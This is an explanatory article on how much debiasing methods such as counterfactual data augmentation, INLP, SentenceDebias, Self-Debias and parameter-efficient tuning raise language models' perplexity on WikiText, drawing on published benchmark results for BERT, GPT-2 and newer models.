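# What debiasing costs language models in perplexity on WikiText

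## What does perplexity on WikiText measure, and what is a debiasing intervention?

Language models absorb stereotypes from the human-written text they learn from. In a sentence about a doctor, for example, a model may give "he" a higher probability than "she". Debiasing is an attempt to weaken such associations after training. It changes the probabilities that the model assigns to words, and this can also shift the probabilities of words unrelated to any stereotype. In *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) thought debiasing might make models worse at predicting naturally occurring text.

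Researchers commonly measure a model's perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, before and after debiasing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Reported effects range from a slight improvement to a complete loss of the ability to predict text.

### Perplexity

A language model works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually single tokens, while BERT splits the rarer word "souvenir" into three ("so", "uven" and "ir"). At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.

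Models differ in what they base that probability on. An autoregressive model, such as GPT-2 or Llama, predicts each token from the tokens before it. A masked model, such as BERT, predicts hidden tokens from the text on both sides.

For an autoregressive model, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. That product shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer, so researchers work with logarithms and take an average. The log-loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually occurred, and its unit is the nat. A probability of 1 gives a log-loss of 0, a probability of 1/2 gives 0.69, and a probability of 1/100 gives 4.6. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log-loss. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a page in the documentation of a widely used software library,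 defines it in this way:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $n$ is the number of tokens.

A small example makes this concrete. Suppose a text opens with "The gold dollar was" and goes on "a coin struck in". Treat each word as one token, and suppose that a model gave the four new tokens these (invented) probabilities:

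| Token | Probability | Log-loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| coin | 1/4 | 1.386 |
| struck | 1/8 | 2.079 |
| in | 1/4 | 1.386 |

The losses add up to about 5.545 nats, or 1.386 per token, and the exponential of 1.386 gives a perplexity of 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Suppose a debiasing method halves the probability of "struck" to 1/16 and leaves the other three probabilities unchanged. The total loss rises to 6.238 nats, the average to 1.560, and the perplexity to 4.76, an increase of 19%.

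Perplexity is the exponential of average log-loss, so the ratio between two perplexities determines the difference in loss. A rise from 30 to 33 increases the loss by ln(33/30) = ln 1.1, or about 0.095 nats per token, and so does a rise from 10 to 11. A rise from 10 to 13 is three points, like the rise from 30 to 33, but it increases the loss by ln 1.3, or about 0.262 nats per token, which is nearly three times as much.

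Raw points are therefore a poor way to compare models that start at different perplexities. The natural measure is the perplexity cost, which is the percentage change in perplexity after debiasing. A negative cost is an improvement. The baseline has to come from the same model measured in the same way, since how the text is split into tokens and how much preceding text the model sees both affect perplexity.

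*Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues, 2022) provides a typical case. GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters, had a perplexity of 25.17 on the WikiText-2 test set. After further training that included copies of sentences with the gender words swapped, its perplexity was 26.60. This is an increase of 5.7%, or 0.055 nats per token. For small increases like this one, the percentage is about 100 times the increase in nats, but the ratio grows with larger increases. Doubling the perplexity, a 100% increase, adds only 0.69 nats per token.

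Because perplexity is an average over tokens, it also doesn't show which tokens became harder to predict. A 10% rise in perplexity could mean that every token became slightly less probable, or that 99 tokens in 100 kept their probability while the hundredth became almost 14,000 times less probable.

### Pseudo-perplexity

Perplexity does not apply directly to masked models such as BERT. These models do not predict each token from only the earlier ones, so they do not provide the probabilities that would be multiplied to calculate it. Hugging Face describes perplexity as not well defined for such models.

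Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, proposed a substitute for perplexity. Their method hides each token of a sentence in turn and records the log probability that the model gives it, with every other token in view. The sum of these log probabilities is the sentence's pseudo-log-likelihood. The pseudo-perplexity of a collection is the exponential of the negative average log probability over all its tokens. The formula is the same as for perplexity, except that each token's probability depends on all the other tokens instead of only the earlier ones.

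That one difference has a large effect on the numbers, as Salazar and colleagues show with the name "San Francisco". The 345-million-parameter GPT-2 has to predict "San" with no preceding words, and assigns it a log probability of −7.749, a chance of less than one in two thousand. It then assigns "Francisco" −0.944. The masked model RoBERTa predicts each word with the other visible, and assigns "San" −0.006 and "Francisco" −1.000. Exponentiating the average losses gives a perplexity of about 77 for GPT-2 and a pseudo-perplexity of about 1.7 for RoBERTa. Almost all of the gap comes from "San", since the two models assign similar probabilities to "Francisco".

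*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) reports a pseudo-perplexity of 4.469 for BERT and a perplexity of 30.158 for GPT-2 small, both measured on the same 10% of WikiText-2. BERT's task was easier because it predicted each token from the text on both sides, while GPT-2 used only the preceding text, so the scores don't show that BERT predicts Wikipedia nearly seven times better.

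Words that span several tokens widen the gap further. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, point out that "souvenir" may be surprising in its sentence, but "so" is easy to guess when "uven" and "ir" follow it. The original method therefore scores such words far too high. They fix this by hiding the word's later pieces along with the target. On a set of short test sentences, this brought BERT's scores much closer to GPT-2's.

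Even two masked models are hard to compare. Salazar and colleagues warn that pseudo-perplexities are comparable only when the models share a vocabulary, which BERT and RoBERTa do not. Procedures also vary. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026) reports a pseudo-perplexity for BERT with 15% of the tokens masked. A percentage increase is still meaningful when one masked model is measured twice by the same procedure. But a 10% increase in pseudo-perplexity and a 10% increase in perplexity are changes in different quantities, and there is no basis for treating them as equal damage.

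### WikiText

WikiText dates from 2016, before any of the models named so far. Merity, Xiong and colleagues built it as a test for language models in *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* because the standard collection of the time, the Penn Treebank, was unlike real writing. The usual version of the Penn Treebank had no capital letters or punctuation and kept only the 10,000 most frequent words. Other large collections contained shuffled sentences, so remembering an earlier paragraph could not help a model.

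Merity and colleagues took whole articles from Wikipedia, and only those that Wikipedia's editors had rated "Good" or "Featured". Articles with these ratings have passed human review for accuracy, neutrality and quality of writing. There were 28,595 of them. WikiText-103 contains them all, while WikiText-2 has a much smaller training portion:

| Portion | Articles | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2, training | 600 | 2,088,628 |
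| WikiText-103, training | 28,475 | 103,227,021 |
| Validation, both collections | 60 | 217,646 |
| Test, both collections | 60 | 245,569 |

The two collections share their validation and test articles, which differ only in vocabulary between the two. Merity and colleagues replaced words that occurred fewer than three times with a placeholder for unknown words, which affects 2.6% of the tokens in WikiText-2 and 0.4% in WikiText-103. The raw version has no such placeholders, so its WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 test sets contain the same 60 articles word for word. The choice of collection therefore matters much more when a study trains on the text than when it only evaluates a model.

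WikiText is edited, factual prose. The samples on Salesforce's *The WikiText Long Term Dependency Language Modeling Dataset* come from articles on the American gold dollar, the video game Super Mario Land and a programmable calculator from 1975. Most long lists have been removed, and a placeholder replaces each mathematical formula. The dataset has no conversation, fiction or informal writing, so unchanged perplexity after debiasing means only that the model still predicts encyclopedia articles as well as it did before.

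### Why the evidence comes from open models

Computing perplexity requires the model's probability for every token in the test text, which a service that returns only finished answers does not supply. Most debiasing methods also require access to the model's internals, because they retrain the model, edit its internal vectors or disable parts of it. The evidence therefore comes mostly from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

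Many of these models are old and small by current standards. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) still uses BERT, ALBERT, GPT-2 medium and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) uses the somewhat newer Llama 3.1. It is an open question how far results from such models apply to the largest commercial systems, and it cannot be answered with perplexity figures from small models.

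### How these studies measure bias

A rise in perplexity means little unless we also know how much the intervention reduced bias. Many debiasing studies measure bias with two collections of test sentences, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, and new work such as *DebiasRAG* (2026) still uses both.

*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) contains 16,995 items on gender, profession, race and religion, collected from crowdworkers in the United States. Each item offers three ways to complete or continue a text. For example, "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" has the options "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (unrelated). A model prefers one option to another if it gives that option the higher probability.

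Two scores come out of this. The stereotype score (ss) is the percentage of items in which the model prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype, and 50% counts as unbiased. The language modeling score (lms) is the percentage of comparisons in which it prefers a meaningful option to the unrelated one, and 100% is ideal. Nadeem and colleagues combine them into a single number, the idealized context association test score, or icat:

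$$\text{icat} = \text{lms} \times \frac{\min(\text{ss},\ 100-\text{ss})}{50}$$

An ideal model has an icat of 100, and a model that always picks the stereotype or always picks the anti-stereotype has an icat of 0. BERT's base version had a language modeling score of 85.4 and a stereotype score of 58.3 on the test set, so its icat was 85.4 × 41.7 / 50, or 71.2. A model with a perfect stereotype score of 50 and a language modeling score of 71.2 would get the same icat. Because icat doesn't show which of the two scores a debiasing method changed, it helps to have both.

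A model that picks its answers at random gets 50 on all three measures. That is a perfect stereotype score, but the model is useless. Meade and colleagues conclude that a debiased model may get a better stereotype score simply by becoming a worse language model. This is the main reason for reporting perplexity next to a bias score. The language modeling score also helps detect this problem, but it is coarse. A model can still rank "soft" above "fish" while its predictions of ordinary text get worse, which raises perplexity.

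CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 pairs of sentences covering nine types of bias, including race, age, disability and religion. The sentences in a pair are identical except for the words that identify a group. In one pair, for example, one sentence describes people who live in trailer parks as alcoholics, and the other describes people who live in mansions that way. The score is again the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the more stereotypical sentence, with 50% as the ideal.

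Nangia and colleagues designed the test for masked models. The name "John" is more common in most text than "Shaniqua", so a model may favor a sentence about John just because the name is more frequent. To account for this, they leave the differing words visible, hide the shared words one at a time, and add up the log probabilities of the shared words. By this measure BERT scored 60.5, RoBERTa 64.1 and ALBERT 67.0. Meade and colleagues later scored the differing words instead, and *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) lists the collection as suitable for autoregressive models too, using ordinary log probabilities.

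Some parts of CrowS-Pairs are very small. Only 105 pairs concern religion, so the religion score moves by almost a full percentage point if the model's preference changes on a single pair. A score of 50% on either collection shows at most that the test detected no preference, and the model may still be biased.

Other studies measure bias in the text a model writes. In *Attention Pruning*, Dasu, Rashid and colleagues (2025) prompt models with sentences about different social groups, use a second model to rate the toxicity of each continuation, and add up how far each group's average is from the overall average. Gupta and colleagues count how often a model continues a sentence about a profession with male or female words. Gains on these measures are not equivalent to gains on StereoSet.

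### Four kinds of intervention

A debiasing intervention is any change to a model, or to how it produces text, that is meant to improve a score of this kind. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) sorts the methods by the stage at which they act, from the model's inputs to its finished outputs. Rewriting a finished output doesn't change the model's probabilities, so it doesn't affect WikiText perplexity. The methods that change those probabilities fall into four groups.

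Some debiasing interventions train the model further, on altered text or with altered settings. The best-known of these is counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), which adds copies of sentences with the group words swapped, so a doctor who is "he" in one sentence is "she" in its copy. Some versions freeze the original model and train only a small set of added parameters, which is called parameter-efficient tuning.

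Projection removes information about a group from the vectors the model uses to represent text. The researcher first estimates a direction that encodes, say, gender. If $b$ is a vector of length one in that direction, projection replaces each vector $v$ with $v - (v \cdot b)\,b$, which has no component along $b$ and is otherwise unchanged.

One debiasing intervention switches off parts of the model by setting selected components to zero, usually attention heads. These are the parallel units that each layer uses to draw information from other tokens, and BERT's base version has 144 of them. The aim is to find heads that contribute much to the bias score and little to prediction.

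Correction during generation adjusts the model's probabilities as it produces each token, without changing its parameters. Self-Debias uses a prompt that encourages the model to produce discriminatory text, then scales down the probabilities of tokens that this prompt made more likely. Researchers can compute perplexity from the adjusted probabilities and compare it with the baseline, as they do for a retrained model.

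## How much do five standard methods cost on the same test?

Meade and colleagues ran five published debiasing methods through the same tests, whereas most debiasing papers test one new method in their own setup. They released their survey in 2021 and presented it at a conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics in May 2022. The models it tested are old now, but researchers still reuse its code, and the five methods are still common baselines.

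### The setup

The survey covers three masked models (BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa) and one autoregressive model, GPT-2 small. Meade and colleagues debiased each separately for gender, race and religion.

Two of the five methods, CDA and Dropout, train the model further on a tenth of English Wikipedia. CDA alters the text, while Dropout instead switches off a larger random share of the model's internal signals during training to try to break up unwanted associations.

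Two more are projection methods. SentenceDebias takes pairs of sentences that differ only in a group word, finds the main directions in which their vectors vary, and removes those directions. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a simple classifier to detect the group from the vectors, removes the information the classifier used, and repeats. The fifth method, Self-Debias, works during generation.

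Meade and colleagues measured bias with StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). SEAT uses a model's internal vectors instead of its predictions. It puts words in bland sentences such as "This is a ___" and compares the resulting vectors, for example to see whether male words lie closer to career words than female words do. It produces an effect size, where 0 means no measured association.

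For perplexity they used 10% of WikiText-2, in sequences of at most 488 tokens.

### Gender debiasing on GPT-2 and BERT

The table shows how much each method changes perplexity and the stereotype score on StereoSet's gender items. All the stereotype scores are above the ideal of 50%, so a lower score is better.

| Method | GPT-2 perplexity | Cost | Stereotype score | BERT pseudo-perplexity | Cost | Stereotype score |
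|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 30.158 | – | 62.65 | 4.469 | – | 60.28 |
| CDA | 35.343 | +17.2% | 64.02 | 4.096 | −8.3% | 59.61 |
| Dropout | 37.370 | +23.9% | 63.35 | 4.202 | −6.0% | 60.66 |
| INLP | 42.534 | +41.0% | 60.17 | 6.152 | +37.7% | 57.25 |
| Self-Debias | 31.909 | +5.8% | 60.84 | 5.494 | +22.9% | 59.34 |
| SentenceDebias | 65.493 | +117.2% | 56.05 | 4.483 | +0.3% | 59.37 |

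SentenceDebias barely changes BERT's perplexity but more than doubles GPT-2's. Self-Debias raises perplexity the least of the five methods on GPT-2 and the second most on BERT. The percentages can't be compared directly between the two models, but the rankings of the methods can, and they differ, so a figure for SentenceDebias means little without the name of the model.

On GPT-2, CDA and Dropout both raise perplexity by about a fifth and worsen the stereotype score. CDA's worse stereotype score is probably not due to chance, because when Meade and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, the score averaged 64.02 with a standard deviation of 0.26. On BERT, Dropout's small apparent harm to the stereotype score disappears over three seeds (60.27 on average, against a baseline of 60.28).

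Self-Debias lowers GPT-2's stereotype score by 1.8 points and increases its loss by 0.056 nats per token. INLP lowers the score by 2.5 points, a little over a third more than Self-Debias, but increases the loss by 0.344 nats, about six times as much. SentenceDebias lowers the score the most, by 6.6 points, but I would not conclude that the model is much fairer, or even clearly fairer, because the other two tests don't show a similar improvement. On CrowS-Pairs, SentenceDebias moves GPT-2 only from 56.87 to 56.11, the same change as Self-Debias, and on SEAT the average effect size rises from 0.113 to 0.251.

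On BERT, SentenceDebias raises perplexity by only 0.3% while lowering the CrowS-Pairs score from 57.25 to 52.29 and the SEAT effect size from 0.620 to 0.434. INLP does better on all three bias tests, with a CrowS-Pairs score of 51.15 and a SEAT effect size of 0.204, but it raises perplexity by 37.7%.

CDA and Dropout improve BERT's pseudo-perplexity. Meade and colleagues suspect that the extra training on Wikipedia explains this, since WikiText is also drawn from Wikipedia. That is plausible for BERT, but GPT-2 had the same extra training and its perplexity went up, so the extra training can't be the whole explanation.

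### How firm are these figures?

An early version of the survey reports different perplexities for BERT, which gives a rough idea of how much the results vary when the same team repeats the work. SentenceDebias raises perplexity by 0.3% in both versions, and Self-Debias raises it by 22.4% in one and 22.9% in the other. Results for the training methods vary more, so differences of a few percent between them deserve little weight. CDA's improvement in perplexity grew from 4.0% in the early version to 8.3% in the later one, and Dropout's grew from 0.9% to 6.0%.

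The early version also covers race and religion:

| Method | Cost on BERT, gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | −4.0% | −4.3% | −3.5% |
| Dropout | −0.9% | −0.9% | −0.9% |
| INLP | +32.8% | +5.0% | +2.9% |
| Self-Debias | +22.4% | +22.6% | +22.6% |
| SentenceDebias | +0.3% | +1.0% | +0.2% |

Dropout has the same figure for gender, race and religion because it uses no group words, so one model serves for all three. INLP raises perplexity a lot for gender and only a little for race and religion. But for race and religion it also failed to reduce bias, and BERT's StereoSet scores rose by 0.3 and 0.6 points. The small increase in perplexity can therefore simply mean that the method did very little.

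INLP's result on GPT-2 also depends on the number of rounds of classifier training. The published survey uses 80 rounds for the masked models but only 10 for GPT-2, because Meade and colleagues found larger numbers unstable there. In the survey's early version, the gender-debiased GPT-2 had a language modeling score of 40.69, which is worse than random guessing. The published score is 91.62. The 41% increase in perplexity is for INLP with 10 rounds, and a different number could give a very different result.

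### Does the language modeling score track perplexity?

Meade and colleagues report a strong negative correlation between perplexity and StereoSet's language modeling score. If that held, the score could stand in for perplexity where nobody has measured it. It would be especially useful for ALBERT and RoBERTa, for which the survey has no perplexities. This table gives the change in language modeling score after gender debiasing, in points:

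| Method | GPT-2 | BERT | ALBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline score | 91.01 | 84.17 | 89.77 | 88.93 |
| CDA | −0.65 | −1.09 | −12.66 | −0.10 |
| Dropout | −0.62 | −1.14 | −12.72 | −0.11 |
| INLP | +0.60 | −3.54 | −3.18 | −0.70 |
| Self-Debias | −1.94 | −0.08 | −0.22 | −0.67 |
| SentenceDebias | −3.59 | +0.03 | −0.79 | +0.01 |

INLP raises GPT-2's perplexity by 41% but also improves its language modeling score. Self-Debias raises BERT's pseudo-perplexity by 23% and leaves the score almost unchanged. CDA and Dropout improve BERT's pseudo-perplexity but lower the score by about a point. In four of the ten cases for GPT-2 and BERT, one measure improves while the other gets worse.

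Removing a single result reverses the sign of the correlation for both models. Across the six GPT-2 results, including the baseline, the correlation is −0.68, but it becomes +0.55 without SentenceDebias. For BERT, it is −0.59, but +0.61 without INLP. Six results are too few to establish a correlation in either direction, but they do show that the score can fail to reflect a large rise in perplexity.

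The ALBERT results are still informative, because a fall of nearly 13 points on such an easy test is hard to dismiss. CDA and Dropout barely change RoBERTa's language modeling score but sharply lower ALBERT's. CDA also lowers ALBERT's stereotype score from 59.93 to 55.85, the largest reduction of any method on that model, though some of that may come from ALBERT having become a worse language model. On RoBERTa, INLP produces the largest reduction in stereotype score, from 66.32 to 60.82, and lowers the language modeling score by 0.7 points. Its effect on RoBERTa's pseudo-perplexity is unknown.

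Which method looks best also depends on the measure. McGill NLP's *Bias Bench* (2022), the leaderboard that accompanies the survey, ranks models by icat, StereoSet's combined score. BERT with Self-Debias comes first with 74.98, although Self-Debias raises its perplexity by 23%. BERT with CDA predicts WikiText better than unmodified BERT but ranks below it, scoring 70.87 to its 71.15. The leaderboard has only eight entries, all from the survey's team and dated April 2022.

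Meade and colleagues conclude that Self-Debias is the strongest of the five methods and improves scores on all the bias benchmarks. The perplexity figures support this choice for GPT-2 but make it much less obvious for BERT. On ALBERT, Self-Debias worsens the StereoSet gender score, raising it from 59.93 to 61.52.

### Performance on other tasks

Besides measuring perplexity, Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the gender-debiased models on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They left out Self-Debias, which only applies to generating text.

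The average scores changed little. Debiased versions of BERT scored between 76.28 (Dropout) and 77.81 (SentenceDebias), compared with 77.74 for the original model. Debiased versions of GPT-2 scored between 72.63 (SentenceDebias) and 74.21 (CDA), compared with 73.01 for the original. SentenceDebias lowered GPT-2's average by only 0.4 points, even though it more than doubled the model's perplexity.

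Meade and colleagues offer two reasons. The methods may not damage a model's internal representations enough to matter for these tasks, and fine-tuning may let the model relearn whatever a task requires. The second reason makes the result less reassuring, because a debiased model used to generate text without fine-tuning has no chance to relearn what it lost.

Some of the small differences are also noise. INLP lowers BERT's average by a point, but the entire fall comes from one task, WNLI, where the score drops from 43.66 to 32.86. *GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025) notes that WNLI has only 71 validation examples and reports margins of error of about 5 to 12 points on it. The clearest real loss is ALBERT with Dropout, which falls from 79.10 to 73.44. Most of that loss comes from a task on judging whether sentences are grammatical, where its score falls from 55.51 to 12.37.

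### Reruns on newer models

The five methods are still regularly used as baselines. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* lists all of them. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) compares its method with CDA on models including Llama 3.2 1B, and with INLP, Self-Debias and SentenceDebias on BERT. *Bias Beyond English* (2025) applies CDA, Dropout and SentenceDebias to multilingual models, with the same dropout rates the survey used for BERT.

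Two papers from 2025 come closer to a replication because they reran baselines from the survey's public code, bias-bench, on newer models. Both used StereoSet's language modeling score instead of WikiText perplexity, so their results can show a collapse in language modeling but not a moderate decline.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasEdit*, tested four of the methods as competitors to their own, which trains small networks to edit a model's weights. These are the changes in language modeling score after gender debiasing:

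| Method | GPT-2 medium | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline score | 93.39 | 94.57 | 93.60 | 95.81 |
| CDA | −0.21 | – | – | – |
| SentenceDebias | +0.29 | −2.65 | −0.61 | −0.22 |
| INLP | −5.15 | −12.50 | +0.35 | −1.43 |
| Self-Debias | −3.47 | −35.93 | −39.28 | −40.04 |

With Self-Debias, the method preferred in the survey, the three newer models score between 54 and 59 on this measure, not far above the 50 expected from random guessing. SentenceDebias, the most damaging method on GPT-2 small, barely lowers Llama 3's score. It also does little to reduce Llama 3's bias, lowering the stereotype score only from 72.25 to 68.55.

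The Self-Debias figures warrant caution. On Llama 3 the loss is 40 points for gender but only 2.5 for race, although the prompts in the original survey differ by just a word or two. The gap could reflect real sensitivity to the prompt or a fault in adapting the method to the new model, and the scores alone don't show which.

Drechsel and Herbold provide a partial check on the survey's results. They ran the methods on seven models, including two versions of Llama 3.2 3B. Self-Debias lowered the language modeling score by an average of 9.7 points for gender, 9.6 for religion and 1.2 for race. The survey found gender losses of less than 2 points on BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, so most of the average loss probably comes from the four models it didn't cover. INLP and SentenceDebias changed the gender average by less than a point.

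Drechsel and Herbold also computed 95% confidence intervals for every score by repeatedly resampling the test items. Given those intervals, they judge the existing methods' benefits to be less clear than the survey suggested. They skipped CDA and Dropout on the Llama models because the extra training was too expensive, and Xu and colleagues have CDA results only for GPT-2 medium. So neither paper has results for further training on a model with a billion or more parameters.

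## Why does further training on balanced text sometimes lower perplexity and sometimes nearly triple it?

Further training on text with swapped group words has lowered BERT's pseudo-perplexity by as much as 14% and raised GPT-2's perplexity by as much as 176%. The swaps seem to account for very little of this. The rest of the training setup matters much more, especially the length of the training examples, the source of the text, and how much the training can change the model's weights.

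### The first experiments

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, proposed CDA for language models trained from scratch. A program copies each training sentence that contains a word from a list of pairs, such as he/she and actor/actress, and replaces every listed word in the copy with its partner. The model then trains on the original text and the altered copies, with its usual objective of predicting the text.

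Swapping gendered words can introduce errors. "Her" corresponds to "him" in some sentences and "his" in others, and a simple swap turns Queen Elizabeth into King Elizabeth. Lu and colleagues therefore tried two versions. The naive version swaps every listed word, while the grammatical version uses part-of-speech tags to choose the right pronoun and doesn't swap words that refer to a named person.

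The model was a two-layer recurrent network, the standard kind of language model before transformers, trained on WikiText-2. Its bias score was the absolute difference between an occupation word's log probability after "He is a" and after "She is a", averaged over many occupations.

| Version | Test perplexity | Cost | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 83.39 | – | 0.054 |
| CDA, grammatical | 84.03 | +0.8% | 0.029 |
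| CDA, naive | 83.63 | +0.3% | 0.008 |
| Embeddings debiased after training | 1128.15 | +1,253% | 0.015 |

Both versions of CDA raised perplexity by less than 1%. The model still saw every original sentence, and the test articles came from the same collection as the training articles. Only about 7,579 of the 36,718 training sentences contained a gendered word. Lu and colleagues think the naive version's slightly smaller increase is a chance result of such a small dataset. The naive version's lower bias score is less surprising, because the bias test uses the same naive swap.

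The intervention in the last row of the table instead changes the word embeddings, the vectors that represent words when they enter the network. Lu and colleagues removed the gender component from the embeddings of gender-neutral words after training had finished, and perplexity rose to 13.5 times its original value. The later layers had learned to work with the old embeddings and were not retrained on the new ones.

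Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, avoided this problem by changing the embeddings during training, so that the other layers could adapt. They took pairs such as "man" and "woman", computed half the difference between the two embeddings in each pair, and found the main directions in which these differences vary. They kept enough directions to cover half of the variation. Then they added a penalty to the training loss:

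$$\mathcal{L}_B = \lambda \lVert NB \rVert_F^2$$

Each row of $N$ is the embedding of a word that should be neutral, and each column of $B$ is a gender direction. The product $NB$ therefore contains every neutral word's component along every gender direction. The penalty is the sum of the squares of these components, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses.

To measure bias, Bordia and Bowman had each model generate a million tokens. They scored each word by the log ratio of how strongly it co-occurs with female and with male words, within ten words on either side. The table gives the average size of these scores and the slope that relates a word's score in the generated text to its score in the training text. A lower positive slope means the model reproduces less of the training text's bias.

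| Penalty strength λ | WikiText-2 perplexity | Cost | Average bias | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.67 | – | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| 0.001 | 67.84 | +0.3% | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 0.01 | 67.78 | +0.2% | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 67.89 | +0.3% | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 69.07 | +2.1% | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 69.36 | +2.5% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| 1.0 | 69.56 | +2.8% | 0.74 | 0.27 |

The best setting is a weak penalty of 0.01, which barely raises perplexity. At 0.5 and above, perplexity rises by 2% to 3%, and most of the reduction in bias disappears. Bordia and Bowman attribute this to the model becoming unstable. The small differences in the table may well be noise. On the Penn Treebank, a penalty of 0.1 lowered perplexity from 62.56 to 62.48.

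These results apply only when the penalty acts on the input embeddings. A language model also has output embeddings, which convert its internal state into word probabilities. When Bordia and Bowman penalized both sets together, perplexity rose much more than when they penalized either set alone. They report detailed results only for the input embeddings.

### Swapping among three or more groups

With two genders, each sentence has only one possible swap, but religion and race allow several and need a rule for choosing among them. *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models* (Xie and Lukasiewicz, 2023) gives a rule for three groups at a time, such as Jewish, Christian and Muslim.

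Replacing each word independently in "The rabbi invited the imam to the synagogue" could produce "The priest invited the rabbi to the mosque", which gives a Christian host a Muslim place of worship. It could also turn both men into priests, which would lose the difference between them. To prevent both errors, the rule assigns a new group to each group in the sentence, never the same one twice, and applies the assignment to every word. If Jewish becomes Christian and Muslim becomes Jewish, the result is "The priest invited the rabbi to the church."

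If there are $N$ groups and a sentence mentions $n$ of them, the number of possible new versions is

$$\frac{N!}{(N-n)!} - 1$$

where the subtraction removes the original sentence. With three groups, a sentence that mentions one of them has two new versions, and a sentence that mentions two or three has five. Xie and Lukasiewicz pick two at random for each sentence. Sentences that mention no group do not enter the training text at all.

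The rule keeps the swaps consistent, but it doesn't ensure that the new sentences make sense. The word lists for race include "black", "white" and "asian", so a black car can become an Asian car. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) built a standard version of CDA, which replaces words with a probability of one half, to check how often such errors occur in real text. A human judge assessed 100 of its decisions for each attribute and found only 40% correct for gender, 23% for age and 6% for religion.

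A more careful version, which uses language models to choose the words and check the results, raised these figures to 77%, 78% and 46%. But it changed only 2% of the relevant sentences for age and 6% for religion, because most had no acceptable swap. People often mention gender in passing, whereas a sentence that mentions a religion is usually about it.

### Why raise dropout?

Dropout, the other training method in Meade and colleagues' survey, needs no swapped text. Researchers routinely use some dropout because it discourages a network from relying too heavily on any one internal signal. More dropout should weaken a link such as the one from "nurse" to "she", since the signal that carries it often disappears.

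Dropout disrupts useful knowledge along with stereotypes, including the link between a person's name and a later mention of the same person. The model needs that link to predict the text of an article. This may be why dropout raised GPT-2's perplexity by 24% in the survey.

### Full fine-tuning and small added parts

Xie and Lukasiewicz compared four ways of training GPT-2 small and BERT base on the same kind of swapped text. They applied CDA to English Wikipedia and trained each model for two passes on a random 20% of the result.

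Full fine-tuning lets every parameter change. The other three are forms of parameter-efficient tuning, and they differ in what they add to the frozen model:

- Prompt tuning adds 16 trainable vectors in front of the input, as if they were extra words.
- Prefix tuning adds 16 trainable vectors in every layer, where the attention heads can draw information from them.
- Adapter tuning adds a small network to every layer. It compresses the layer's output to a few dimensions, expands it again, and adds the result to the original output.

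For gender debiasing, prompt tuning trains 12,288 parameters, prefix tuning 294,912 and adapter tuning 304,320, compared with about 124 million for full fine-tuning of GPT-2. The results below are averages over five runs with different random seeds. Perplexity is measured on the first 10% of WikiText-2, and stereotype scores on StereoSet's gender items.

| Method | GPT-2 perplexity | Cost | Stereotype score | BERT pseudo-perplexity | Cost | Stereotype score |
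|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 29.669 | – | 62.65 | 5.167 | – | 60.28 |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.778 | +175.6% | 61.88 | 5.517 | +6.8% | 56.43 |
| Prefix tuning | 31.400 | +5.8% | 61.35 | 4.425 | −14.4% | 57.82 |
| Prompt tuning | 30.630 | +3.2% | 61.30 | 4.641 | −10.2% | 58.07 |
| Adapter tuning | 35.255 | +18.8% | 60.33 | 4.931 | −4.6% | 56.04 |

Full fine-tuning raises GPT-2's perplexity the most and lowers its stereotype score the least. It adds about 1.01 nats per token and lowers the score by only 0.8 points, compared with 0.03 nats and 1.4 points for prompt tuning, and 0.17 nats and 2.3 points for adapter tuning. Perplexity after full fine-tuning varied by less than 1% across the five seeds, so an unlucky run can't explain the increase.

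On CrowS-Pairs, adapter tuning also reduces bias the most. It lowers GPT-2's score from 56.87 to 52.29 and BERT's from 57.25 to 51.68. Prompt tuning reduces bias in GPT-2 but raises BERT's score slightly, to 57.56.

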